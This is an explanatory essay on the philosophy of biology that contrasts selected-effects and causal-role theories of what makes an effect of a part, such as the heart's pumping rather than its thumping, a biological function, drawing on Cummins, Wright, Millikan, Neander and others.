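# Selected-effects and causal-role theories of biological function

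## What it means to say that a part has a function

Biologists often describe a part of an organism by saying what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and kidneys are for clearing waste from it. That job is the part's function, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about what gives a part one function rather than another. According to The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, two answers have dominated the literature since the 1980s. On the selected-effects theory, a part's function depends on its evolutionary past, while on the causal-role theory it depends on what the part does inside a larger system.

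The heart is the standard example because it both pumps blood and makes a sound. William Harvey, the English physician who demonstrated the circulation of the blood, mentioned both effects in *On the Motion of the Heart and Blood in Animals* (1628). He compared the heartbeat to a horse drinking. Each swallow sends water to the stomach and makes a sound, and each motion of the heart sends blood into the arteries and makes a pulse that "can be heard within the chest". Yet Harvey immediately added that the heart has one action, which is to transmit and distribute the blood.

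Biologists call pumping blood the heart's function and the thumping sound a side effect. But healthy hearts thump as regularly as they pump, throughout their lives, so we need an argument for why only pumping counts as a function. *Teleological Explanations* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2025) gives the sceptic's version of the problem, in which pumping blood is just something a heart does, like thumping, unless a purpose can be part of what causes hearts to exist.

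Parts of organisms have many effects that are not their functions. Noses hold up glasses, and zebra stripes entertain tourists on safari, but neither of these is a function. A part can also have a function that it is unable to carry out: a stomach that shuts down after a drug overdose is still an organ for digesting food. These examples count against an answer reported in *The Strangeness of Functions* (2019) by the philosopher Justin Garson, who defends a version of the selected-effects theory. He writes that when he asks biologists what functions are, they often reply that the function of a trait (any heritable part, feature or behaviour of an organism) is just what it does. People also use "function" more loosely to mean "effect", as when someone says that poor school results are a function of malnutrition. In that sense the heart's thump would be a function too, so the looser sense does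 not help to distinguish functions from other effects.

### Three demands on a theory

Philosophers usually ask three things of a theory of function. It should explain why a part is there. It should distinguish functions from lucky benefits, such as the nose's ability to hold up glasses. And it should allow for malfunction, in which a part fails to do what it is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) describes these demands as canonical, but notes that not everyone accepts them and that they are not strict tests of adequacy.

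The case for requiring a function to explain why a part is there rests on how biologists talk. Garson's main example is "The function of zebra stripes", a paper by the biologist Tim Caro and colleagues, which argues that stripes deter biting flies, notably the tsetse flies that carry sleeping sickness. Caro's group listed five "functional hypotheses" and described the same five as factors that might have driven the evolution of the zebra's coat. They also gathered records of where tsetse flies and predators used to live, which they would not have needed if they had only wanted to know what stripes do today. A few years later they published "Why is the giant panda black and white?" These biologists seem to treat what stripes are for and why zebras have them as the same question.

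That is good evidence about Caro but weaker evidence about biology as a whole. Godfrey-Smith (1993) points out in *Functions* that researchers in biochemistry, developmental biology and much of neuroscience assign functions with no apparent reference to evolution or selection.

Usefulness alone doesn't distinguish functions from lucky benefits. Carl Hempel, whose 1959 essay helped to start the modern debate, proposed that the heartbeat's function is to circulate the blood because circulation secures conditions that the organism needs in order to work properly. He thought that heart sounds don't secure any such conditions. But Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), the paper that introduced the causal-role theory to most philosophers, cites an earlier remark by Frankfurt and Poole that heart sounds do contribute to health and survival, because doctors use them in diagnosis. Cummins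 adds that adrenalin speeds up the metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, though this is not adrenalin's function.

Malfunction matters most in medicine, where researchers who call a part dysfunctional often mean that a doctor might want to fix or replace it. Philosophers call the possibility of malfunction the "normative" side of function. Garson uses the word to mean only that a part can have a function it cannot perform, without implying anything about values or what is good.

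Some philosophers reject this demand, including Cummins, Paul Davies and Arno Wouters. Davies and Wouters deny that malfunction is an important part of how biologists assign functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart that has a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, and may not circulate enough blood to sustain life. On Cummins's view, such a heart lacks the function, although one would expect to hear that it has the function and fails to perform it.

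Cummins also rejects the demand that a function explain why the part is there. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright, "Because it casts a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer, but only because a person put the upright there for that reason. Suppose instead that an ancient building collapsed, a piece of stone fell on a zodiac mosaic and stuck, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Cummins says that telling the time is the stone's function, yet the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Nobody put hearts into animals either, so he concludes that what a heart does cannot explain why animals have hearts, though it can explain how the system around the heart does what it does.

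### How an effect could explain its own cause

The sundial example illustrates a more general problem, backward causation. Causes normally come before their effects, as when a coffee cup tips over and then stains the carpet. But a zebra must have stripes before they can keep off flies. If this effect explains why the zebra has stripes, something later seems to be causing something earlier. Hearts raise the same problem, since a heart has to exist before it can pump.

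Hempel denied that functions explain the presence of anything. An artificial pump can also keep blood moving, so the need for circulation gives no grounds for expecting a heart in particular. He thought functions seem to explain presence partly because of hindsight, since anyone who asks why animals have hearts already knows that they do.

A mind can also explain how something can be present because of its effects. If someone swallows *Lactobacillus* bacteria because they make the gut more acidic, the bacteria are in the gut because of what they do. This doesn't require backward causation, since the person's belief about the effect came first. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends this pattern to all of nature. He holds that functions require a designer, observes that organisms are full of functions, and infers that God exists. Michael Ruse, another philosopher, agrees that functions require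 a designer but denies that organisms, strictly speaking, have any. In his view, biologists who speak of functions are using a metaphor, which is worth keeping because it helps them discover things. Garson finds both conclusions too extreme and appeals to natural selection.

Charles Darwin named natural selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The process requires variation among the members of a population, inheritance, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and differences in fitness, which is an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing. Darwin wrote that individuals with a useful variation "will have the best chance of being preserved in the struggle for life", and they tend to pass the variation on to their offspring. Small differences in fitness add up over generations. Suppose one animal in ten in a herd has stripes, and striped animals leave 1.1 surviving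 foals for every one that plain animals leave, because flies bite them less. If striped animals have striped foals and plain animals have plain ones, striped animals will be the majority after 24 generations.

Resolving the puzzle requires distinguishing a type of trait from its instances. Stripes are a type that recurs in generation after generation of zebras, and the stripes on one zebra are an instance. The stripes on a zebra born this year did nothing to bring themselves about. But if Caro is right, the stripes of earlier zebras kept flies off them, so those zebras left more foals, which is part of the reason there are striped zebras now. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, what past "tokens" (instances) of a type did can explain why present tokens exist. "Zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies" can therefore be true without any effect coming before its cause.

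Cummins knew of this reply in 1975 but rejected it, objecting that selection only weeds out organisms whose inherited plan already specifies the trait and has no influence on what the plan specifies. His objection is stronger against an explanation of why one particular zebra has stripes than against an explanation of why stripes are common among zebras, and Caro was asking about zebras in general.

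### The two theories in brief

The debate took its present shape in the 1970s, with an article by Larry Wright in 1973 and Cummins's paper two years later. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander afterwards tied Wright's approach to natural selection. The basic idea is a good deal older, though. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds it in three papers that Goblot, a French philosopher of science, wrote at the beginning of the twentieth century. (Cummins's paper also contains the phrase "selected-effects", but he uses it for a different group of theories, Hempel's among them.)

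According to the selected-effects theory, also called the etiological theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but on this account the sound is not a function because it did not contribute to those animals' success.

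A theory of this kind meets all three demands. The history of selection explains why there are hearts. It also rules out the benefit doctors get from listening to hearts as a function, because that benefit came too late to influence the selection of hearts. Finally, the theory allows for malfunction. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping, because it belongs to a type whose past instances spread by pumping.

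Harvey identified the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, so he can hardly have meant anything about natural selection. Critics of the selected-effects theory infer that selection is no part of the concept of function. Millikan replies that she is not analysing a concept. Garson, similarly, wants to know what functions are, as a chemist might want to know what gold is, and people could recognise gold long before anyone knew its chemistry. This seems a fair answer, but someone who defends the theory this way can no longer support it just by reporting what people mean by the word "function".

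According to the causal-role theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of how the part came to be there. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

On Cummins's causal-role theory, whether thumping is a function of the heart depends on which capacity someone is trying to explain. Cummins thinks that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because nobody explains a capacity of the body by citing the noise. If psychologists were to explain some mental disposition by the heart's regular thumping, he says, the sentence would not sound odd. For a selected-effects theorist, whether thumping is a function depends on the heart's history of selection, regardless of what anyone is studying.

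Cummins was willing to give up the notion of malfunction, but Godfrey-Smith argues that Cummins's theory does not require this. Most hearts can pump, and their pumping helps to explain what the circulatory system can do. A causal-role theorist can say that a heart that cannot pump is malfunctional by comparison with those that can. That judgment would depend on the choice of system and capacity, just as the function itself does.

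## The heart and the jaw: function as contribution to a capacity

Cummins held that functions explain what a system can do. He was arguing against Hempel and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who had assumed that stating a part's function is meant to explain why the part is there.

One of Nagel's examples was chlorophyll, whose function is to enable plants to photosynthesise. He took this to mean that plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll, so anyone who knows that a plant photosynthesises can deduce that it contains chlorophyll. Cummins objects that a part can have a function without being necessary. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, though the right kidney could do this alone. He also objects that not every deduction is an explanation. We can work out a building's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building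 is so tall. In the same way, photosynthesis is good evidence of chlorophyll, but the chlorophyll explains the photosynthesis, not the other way round.

Cummins doesn't think natural selection can rescue the older view. Besides objecting that selection only weeds out inherited plans, he cites the contractile vacuole, a small sac in many single-celled organisms. In fresh water, it expels the water that keeps seeping in and would otherwise burst the cell. Some marine species have the same sac but no excess water to expel. Cummins thinks the sac's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both places, so expelling water can't be the explanation. The argument is weak because the marine species may have inherited the sac from freshwater ancestors in which selection favoured it for expelling water. But his positive claim doesn't depend on this argument. The fact that the sac expels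 water explains how a freshwater cell avoids bursting, and we need that explanation before we can say how the sac helps the cell survive.

### The definition, applied twice to the heart

Cummins compares this kind of explanation to an account of an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker can do one of the required tasks and the tasks are done in the right order. Workers can do other things too, but a worker's function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, a task may be a function with respect to one and irrelevant to the other.

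His definition generalises the example. Take a part x of a system s. The function of x is to do F, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do G, if and only if x is able to do F in s, and A appropriately and adequately explains how s can do G, partly by citing x's ability to do F. The heart can satisfy this definition in two quite different ways:

| | Circulating blood | Producing body sounds |
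|---|---|---|
| Part (x) | the heart | the heart |
| What the part does (F) | pumps blood | makes a throbbing sound at various speeds |
| Containing system (s) | the circulatory system | the circulatory system |
| Capacity explained (G) | carrying oxygen, food and waste | making a characteristic noise at various speeds and volumes |
| Analysis (A) | the heart pumps, the vessels carry blood, valves keep it flowing one way and the kidneys filter it | each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heart supplies the throb |

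Relative to the second analysis, the thump is a function and not a side effect.

On this definition, a part cannot have a function that it is unable to perform. (Cummins sets aside the sense of "function" that depends on what designers intend, in which a safety device may have the function of preventing accidents even if it can't prevent any.) An organism as a whole has no function unless it belongs to something larger, as a bee belongs to a hive.

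Cummins described the body-sounds analysis himself, and he saw little point in it. He proposed that an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's, when they differ from it in kind, and when the parts need a complex organisation to produce it. The body-sounds analysis does badly on all three criteria, since noisy parts make a noisy whole with hardly any organisation. Cummins's best example of an interesting analysis is a machine that can solve logic problems although its parts can only store ones and zeros. The analysis of circulation probably falls between these two.

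The tests are matters of degree, and Cummins admits that they draw no sharp line: "This may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it." Summaries of his view tend to leave out this caution. Both Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* present him as holding that, for someone investigating the sounds of circulation, the heart's function is to make noise. Cummins grants that making noise may be the heart's function relative to some analysis, but he denies that the body-sounds analysis should support that claim. Yet only the word "appropriately" in his definition excludes that analysis, and he explains the word only through the tests.

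### Too many functions

Cummins had complained that earlier theories allowed too many functions. He wrote that for any effect of a part, we can find some condition of the body that it helps to maintain. The appendix, for instance, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Critics then made the same complaint about his own theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Paul Griffiths's example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve. The dirt helps to explain how the pipe controls the flow of liquid, but it seems odd to call this the dirt's function. Tumours are a more troubling case, because a tumour that contributes to a patient's death seems to acquire the function of killing when someone analyses how the patient's body failed.

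Cummins's tests exclude the dirt, because blocking a liquid is neither simpler than controlling its flow nor very different from it. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) make a similar reply to critics who say that Cummins's theory gives clouds the function of making rain. They argue that scientists don't analyse clouds in Cummins's way because the water cycle has too little organisation to make such an analysis worthwhile.

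The tests don't rule out tumours, though. A spreading cancer draws in a blood supply, sheds cells that survive in the bloodstream and starts new growths in other organs. Each step is simpler than the resulting failure of the body and different in kind, and the steps have to fit together in a fairly complicated way.

A defender could instead restrict the capacities that count, for example to survival and reproduction, as goal-contribution theories do. Cummins considered and rejected a restriction of this kind. Suppose pigeons had plenty of food nearby and no serious predators, so that flying no longer helped to maintain their species. We would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly, and anatomists would still want to explain how the wings do it. He seems right, but the example shows only that some capacities deserve a functional analysis even when they don't help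 a species survive, not that every capacity does.

Paul Davies restricts functions to hierarchically organised systems, where a part's effect counts as a function if it contributes, through that organisation, to something the larger system can do. A beating heart makes the breastbone vibrate, but the vibration contributes nothing to the circulatory system's larger capacities, so it isn't a function. The restriction rules out some such side effects, but it is less clear that it rules out the effects of tumours, since cancer also depends on organisation at several levels.

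Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, tries to say what kind of organisation matters. In his view, Cummins's tests pick out "symptoms" of an interesting analysis without saying what makes it interesting. Craver proposes that the containing system should be a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities regularly produce some result. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin, which keeps the same volume if we stir it or swap one spoonful for another. But a heart and a kidney can't swap places, the heart has to be the right size for the vessels connected to it, and blood has to pass through the lungs before it carries fresh oxygen to the rest of the body.

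For Craver, describing the heart's function means describing how the heart fits into this arrangement. The description can include more or less of the heart's surroundings. By itself, the heart only contracts. With blood, it expels blood. With properly arranged veins and arteries, it pumps blood through the circulatory system, and if the blood contains oxygen, it distributes oxygen to the body. Researchers can test such descriptions by removing, moving or replacing parts and checking what happens to the whole. This is an improvement on Cummins, who was willing to leave the analysis as a flow chart even if it didn't show how actual organs carry out the steps.

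But Craver's theory attributes functions almost as freely as Cummins's, and he intends it to. He remarks that the heart's "glub-blub noises" are irrelevant to circulation but may be relevant to a diagnostic mechanism. He also allows the containing system to be destructive, since heart disease and hardening of the arteries have mechanisms too. Which mechanism we describe depends on what we want to understand, build, control or predict. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that if functions depend on an investigator's perspective, then so do the levels of a mechanism, so Craver can't treat the levels as real while making functions perspectival. Weber, however, thinks a causal-role theorist could treat functions as objective features of organisms by adopting a different understanding of how functions depend on our interests.

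The remaining option is to accept that a tumour's effects can be functions for a pathologist explaining a death, though not for a physiologist explaining how a healthy body works. Griffiths (2006), in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, calls the causal notion of function "very liberal" and observes that pathologists may study what a trait contributes to disease. Tumours are a serious counterexample if a theory of function has to separate what a part is for from what it merely does. But someone explaining how a cancer spreads doesn't need that distinction, and Cummins was giving an account of explanations of that sort.

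### Hearts that cannot pump

Cummins and Davies both accept that a heart that can't pump lacks the function of pumping. Davies adds that people resist this because they have seen many similar organs that pump, so they expect this one to pump as well. Strictly speaking, he says, the heart is non-functional rather than malfunctional, because "natural traits cannot malfunction".

Davies also argues that selected-effects theorists can't explain malfunction any better. Suppose the relevant type is "things that selection favoured for pumping". A heart that can't pump doesn't seem to belong to that type, so it has no function that it could fail to perform. But selection can favour a type because of what many of its members did, without every member having to do it, so a heart that can't pump can still belong to the type.

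A causal-role theorist who wants to allow for malfunction can follow Godfrey-Smith and compare the broken heart with hearts that work. Rubner, in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, builds such a comparison into the definition. For Rubner, a part's function is a typical way that parts of its type contribute to some activity of the larger system, so a heart that can't pump can still have the function of pumping. This raises a problem if "typical" just means "common". An epidemic that damaged nearly every heart in a species would then take away the hearts' function, when we would want to say that it had made them malfunction.

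### How anatomists study a jaw

Cummins was mainly interested in psychology, and by the early 1990s most philosophers of biology favoured the selected-effects theory. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder replied that functional anatomists already use a concept very close to Cummins's when they study how bones, muscles and ligaments work.

Amundson and Lauder trace the field's vocabulary to a 1965 paper by Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, who distinguished a feature's function from its biological role. A muscle's function is what its physical form enables it to do, described without reference to the animal's environment. Its biological role is how the animal uses it in that environment during its life. Bock and von Wahlert counted capacities as functions even if the animal never uses them. They suggested that an anatomist might study a muscle at 40 percent of its resting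 length, although the muscle never contracts by more than 10 percent in life. Cummins is stricter, since he counts only capacities that help explain what the larger system does.

Amundson and Lauder's main example is a hypothetical fish that crushes snails with its jaw. The jaw is the containing system, and crushing is the capacity to be explained. If one muscle draws two bones together when it contracts, and this helps explain how the jaw crushes, then drawing the bones together is a function of that muscle.

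How much this analysis explains depends on how complex the jaw is. In a very simple jaw, the muscle might just force the two bones together on whatever lies between them. The muscle's force is then hardly simpler than the crushing or different from it, so by Cummins's tests the analysis has little value. In a more complex jaw, the muscle might be much too weak to do the crushing alone. It might move one bone into a position where the bone can support part of a rolling and grinding motion, and it might have to do this at a particular moment, in coordination with other muscles. The analysis then explains a good deal, because the muscle pulls in one dimension while the jaw moves in three.

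This analysis requires no knowledge of how the jaw evolved. An anatomist may have picked the jaw because the fish eats snails, but the diet plays no part in the analysis. If the fish turned out to make mating sounds with its jaw too, the anatomist might test the muscle under new conditions but would have no reason to change the account of what the muscle does in crushing.

Amundson and Lauder argue that a selected-effects theorist could not say the same things in different words. They follow Bock and von Wahlert in holding that the parts of a jaw usually share the biological role of the whole jaw, such as chewing food. If selection favoured the jaw for chewing, every muscle and bone in it has the same selected function. Yet each of them does something different, and the anatomist wants to know about those differences. A selected-effects theorist could reply that selection favoured each muscle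 for its own contribution. That may be true of many muscles, but it needs evidence in each case, and selection cannot have favoured a capacity that no animal ever used.

Anatomists also use causal roles to study how bodies can evolve. They might ask, for example, how the jaw would work if one muscle were heavier. If even small changes would stop the mouth from opening properly, the present arrangement limits how the jaw can evolve. Amundson and Lauder cite Emerson's study of the frog's pectoral girdle, the bones that support its front legs. In several groups of frogs, the girdle's starting arrangement predicted how its shape later changed, even though the frogs lived in different environments. Lauder (1994) argues that functions and behaviours, like bones, can be homologous, roughly meaning that different species inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists can then trace a function's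 history without using that history to define the function.

### The missing history

Amundson and Lauder's other argument is that anatomists can rarely discover a part's selected function. They would have to show that selection acted on the structure in the population where it arose, and did so because of one particular effect. Many structures are hundreds of millions of years old, and the environments they evolved in have changed enormously. Amundson and Lauder think the practical difficulties are insurmountable for fossils.

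They describe insect wings as a best case for identifying a selected function, because researchers can at least test physical models. Kingsolver and Koehl found in 1985 that short wings gave model insects no aerodynamic advantage but did help them warm up, which allows muscles to work faster. So wings may have first spread because they warmed insects, and selection for flight may have begun only once wings had reached a certain size. But nobody knows when that was, and large wings still help insects warm up. An anatomist examining a medium-sized early wing couldn't tell whether its selected function was warmth or flight.

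Living animals present a different difficulty, because biologists may know which effect selection favoured without knowing which trait produced it. Suppose they mark the insects in a wild population and find that those that can't fly for long tend not to mate. Average flight time increases, but so do wing area, body mass, the levels of various enzymes and perhaps even leg length, since many traits share genes or develop together.

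These are good reasons to be careful about particular claims, but they don't show that functions have nothing to do with selection, since a part may have a selective history that nobody can recover. Amundson and Lauder agree that their reservations are mostly about what biologists can know, and they accept both concepts of function, a position called function pluralism. Their contrast is also less sharp for extinct animals, because an anatomist can measure a living fish's jaw muscles at work but usually has to infer an extinct fish's muscles from its bones. That still seems easier than inferring what selection favoured, because the anatomist can use mechanics and living relatives as evidence.

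### Recognising a heart

An anatomist who wants to know what hearts do must first identify them. Karen Neander argued in 1991 that this requires selected functions. In her view, hearts vary too much between species to be identified by their form. A malformed heart may not pump, but it still belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping. If she is right, causal-role theorists need the selected-effects theory to identify the organs they study.

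Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists usually classify parts by homology. The forelimbs of humans, bats, moles and whales are homologous, although these animals use them for very different things. Anatomists recognise homologous parts by their fine structure, their connections to other parts and their origin in the embryo. The word "kneecap" describes a bone by what it does, but anatomists call that bone the patella, and in some species it is too small to cap the knee. Mammalian heart muscle has distinctive discs connecting its cells, so an anatomist with a microscope could identify a heart that had never pumped. Amundson and Lauder concede that homology can't be used to classify hearts across all animals. Mollusc hearts are not homologous to ours, and biologists group the two together because of what they do.

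Rosenberg and Neander (2009), in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, answer that descent isn't enough to classify even homologous parts. If all living things share an ancestor and common descent were all that mattered, all organs would count as the same kind. Homology is sameness that results from common descent, so anatomists must first say in what respect two parts are the same. Rosenberg and Neander argue that anatomists often do this by considering selected functions.

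Rosenberg and Neander's main example is another jaw. Two small bones in the mammalian ear, the hammer and the anvil, are homologous to two bones in the jaw hinge of reptiles, and both pairs are homologous to parts of the gill arches of fish. These parts look very different, and in early fish the gill arches were made of cartilage. Biologists link them through intermediate forms such as *Morganucodon*, a small mammal of the Upper Triassic in which the two bones served in both the jaw and the ear. Rosenberg and Neander say that biologists can identify such different structures as "the same" because selection explains how one changed into another.

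The example does show that thinking about function can help biologists trace descent, but it is less clear that the function has to be a selected one. A causal-role theorist can accept that the bones of *Morganucodon* worked in both the jaw and the ear, because this describes what the bones did. Biologists appeal to selection when they explain why the bones later left the jaw. Embryos provide further evidence of descent, because the ear bones and the jaw bones develop from corresponding structures. Rosenberg and Neander ask how anyone knows that the structures in two embryos correspond, and suspect that the answer will often involve selected functions again.

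Rosenberg and Neander also suspect that anatomists' ordinary vocabulary relies on selection. Someone who compares the bumps on an ancient skull with those on a known skull is already calling the object a skull and its material bone, and they think these words presuppose adaptation. But anatomists recognised skulls and bones long before Darwin. Rosenberg and Neander could reply, as Garson does about Harvey, that people can recognise something without knowing its true nature. That reply is about what skulls are, and an anatomist can measure jaws without settling that question.

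Griffiths sides with Amundson and Lauder. He argues that categories based on descent include abnormal parts just as easily as categories based on selected function do. He also points out that selected functions depend on homology, since selection over many generations requires a lineage of parts that count as the same part. Rosenberg and Neander accept this, but think biologists also need selected functions to divide a large homologous group into smaller ones, such as wings and arms among vertebrate forelimbs. Griffiths can make many of these divisions by descent. Sparrow wings and flamingo wings, for example, belong together as bird wings, within the wider group of forelimbs that includes a lizard's front legs. Descent does not justify grouping bat wings with bird wings, though, because they are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. To group them together, biologists have to appeal to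 what wings do or what selection favoured them for.

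## The leaking gas hose: from useful consequences to natural selection

Anatomists can explain how a jaw muscle works without asking why animals have it. Larry Wright thought that people who state a function usually do mean to explain why something is there, and he built this into the definition he published in 1973. For Wright, the function of X is Z when:

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
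- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping satisfies both clauses. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and blood circulates because the hearts are there. Thumping satisfies clause (b) but not clause (a). Clause (b) rules out the opposite kind of case. Wright's example was the oxygen in our blood, which is there because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. Combining with haemoglobin isn't the oxygen's function, because it is how oxygen gets into the blood, not a result of its being there.

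Godfrey-Smith says that definitions of function in the 1960s ran to at least six lines. He thinks Wright needed only two because Wright expected less of an explanation. Hempel had wanted to deduce the presence of hearts from the need for circulation, but no such deduction works. On the looser view behind Wright's definition, we explain something by ruling out some of the alternatives or making them less likely, and which alternatives matter depends on the context. What hearts do can then help explain why animals have them, even if something else could have circulated the blood.

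Wright also insisted that functions differ from lucky accidents. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which a screw falls into a machine and makes a connection that the machine needs to run. The designer had not realised that the connection was needed. Kitcher thinks the screw has the function of making the connection. On Wright's definition it doesn't, since the screw is there only because it fell. But if a mechanic later finds the screw and leaves it in place because of what it does, it seems to satisfy both clauses from then on.

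Clause (a) deliberately doesn't specify how doing Z leads to X's being there. As Amundson and Lauder note, Wright wanted one definition that would apply equally to people's choices and to natural selection. An effect doesn't have to precede its cause in either case. The mechanic's belief about the screw comes before the decision to leave it there, and earlier hearts explain why current ones are there, as with stripes.

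One consequence is that the first instance of a new trait has no function. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, imagines a mutation that gives one male sperm that kill other males' sperm inside the female. He has a great advantage over his rivals, but he has the killer sperm by luck. His sons have them because they helped him reproduce, so in the sons, killing rival sperm can be a function.

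Wright might not have accepted this way of filling in his definition. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" boils down to "X is there because things like X did Z in the past". He thought X might be there now because of what is true of it now, and she objects that he never explained how one present fact could cause another. For this reason she sees "no overlap at all" between his analysis and her own, although Godfrey-Smith treats her work as a refinement of Wright's. Her objection seems right, at least for organisms, because Wright's two clauses allow for a history that avoids backward causation but don't specify one.

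### How a leak could have a function

In *Wright on Functions*, Boorse (1976) argued that Wright's definition gives functions to things that have none. Suppose a hose carrying poisonous gas springs a leak. Anyone who tries to seal it breathes the gas and passes out, so the leak stays open. People pass out because the leak is there, which satisfies clause (b). The leak is still there because it makes people pass out, which satisfies clause (a). The definition therefore implies that the leak's function is to knock out the people who come to repair it.

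In Boorse's other well-known case, an obese man avoids exercise because of his weight and stays obese because he doesn't exercise. His obesity persists because of one of its own effects, but nobody would say that the function of obesity is to prevent exercise.

A defender of Wright could try to restrict "there because" to how a thing began. The hose might have split because its rubber was old, not because a leak would knock anyone out. But new traits also begin for unrelated reasons, since mutations don't happen because they would be useful. Applied to the origin of hearts as a type, the restriction therefore threatens to exclude hearts along with the leak. It works better when applied to the origin of each individual heart. A heart forms in an embryo today partly because earlier hearts pumped, which kept the embryo's ancestors alive. The leak is a single, long-lasting one, with no earlier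 leaks whose effects helped produce it.

One could also require the effect to be beneficial, but then one has to say what must benefit, since knocking people out helps the leak persist. Boorse's answer, a goal-contribution theory, was that functions contribute to an organism's present goals. (Self-maintenance accounts, such as that of Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), appeal instead to how a living system is organised to maintain itself.) Wright could not simply adopt Boorse's answer, because his main complaint about goal theories was that a part can contribute to a goal by luck, as the screw does.

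Godfrey-Smith gives a simpler version of Boorse's problem. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the stream would wash the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one. The small rock is there because it supports the larger one, but doing so is not its function.

### Copies of things that worked

Millikan requires functional items to have the right kind of ancestry. She states the definition only roughly in the 1989 paper, because the full version takes up two chapters of her 1984 book. An item A has F as a proper function, her term for what an item is supposed to do because of its history, if it satisfies one of two conditions:

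1. A is a reproduction of earlier items, such as a copy or a copy of a copy. Those items actually performed F, partly because they had the properties that A has copied, and A exists because they performed it.
2. A is the product of an earlier device that had F as a proper function and that normally gets F done by producing things like A.

The leak is not a copy of an earlier leak, so it fails the first condition. No device made the leak as a way of knocking people out, so it fails the second. The small rock fails both conditions for the same reasons. The man's obesity today is a continuation of his obesity yesterday, not a copy of it. Even if he inherited a tendency to obesity from his parents, preventing exercise would be its function only if he had the tendency because it had kept them from exercising, and there is no reason to think so.

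The second condition covers new things. Suppose a cuttlefish settles on an unfamiliar kind of seabed and its skin takes on a pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before. The pattern can't be a copy, but the mechanism that produced it has the function of hiding the animal by producing patterns, so the pattern has the function of hiding the animal too. Millikan calls such functions derived. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that critics who think Millikan's theory can't give functions to traits that first appear during an animal's lifetime have misunderstood this part of it. Derived functions also allow Millikan to include artefacts. A can opener built on a new principle has no ancestors, but its maker intended it to open cans, and on her account intentions have proper functions too.

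*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) confines its definition to organisms and mentions natural selection explicitly. Under this definition, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. (Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.) This excludes the leak, the rock and the obesity, since none of them spread by helping ancestors to reproduce.

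An example that Buller takes from Godfrey-Smith shows why it matters that the effect helped the organism. In fruit flies, a gene called the segregation distorter disrupts the development of sperm that carry the alternative version. A male with one copy of the distorter passes it on in 95 to 99 percent of his working sperm, while males with two copies are sterile or die young. The gene exists today because earlier copies disrupted sperm in this way, yet biologists don't call this its function. If any effect that got something copied counted as a function, the disruption would be one. Neander's definition rules this out because the disruption doesn't contribute to the flies' fitness.

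Millikan's and Neander's definitions both allow for malfunction. A diseased heart can't pump, so on a literal reading of Wright's clause (b), pumping is not its function. Wright could reply that hearts tend to pump, but Millikan raises a difficulty for a similar reply he made about purposeful behaviour. Any threshold for how strong a tendency must be seems arbitrary. She thinks it is a mistake to start with successful cases and then stretch the definition to cover failures. Her definition and Neander's need no such threshold, because both depend on what earlier hearts did, not on whether the diseased heart can pump.

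A trait can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Millikan suggests that most of an animal's mating displays might fail to attract a mate, but attracting mates can still be what they are for if enough earlier displays succeeded to keep the behaviour going. She adds that resembling things that work is not enough to give something a function, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, while an oar that breaks is still an oar.

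Derived functions allow for another kind of failure. If the cuttlefish's mechanism malfunctions and turns its skin white on a black seabed, the white pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, even though no white pattern could hide it there.

### What Harvey didn't know

Defining function in terms of natural selection raises a problem, because Harvey wrote of "the motion and function of the heart", in one English translation, long before Darwin proposed natural selection. Millikan lists Boorse, Nagel, Wright, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter among the philosophers who have objected to selection-based definitions on grounds of this kind. Wright thought natural selection explains why organs are there, but he didn't want to make it part of what "function" means.

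Harvey poses little difficulty for Wright's own definition, since someone can believe that hearts are there because they pump without having any theory of how this came about. People held such beliefs before Darwin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ancient physician Galen held that the existence of the body's parts, as well as their structure, must be explained by what they do for the whole organism.

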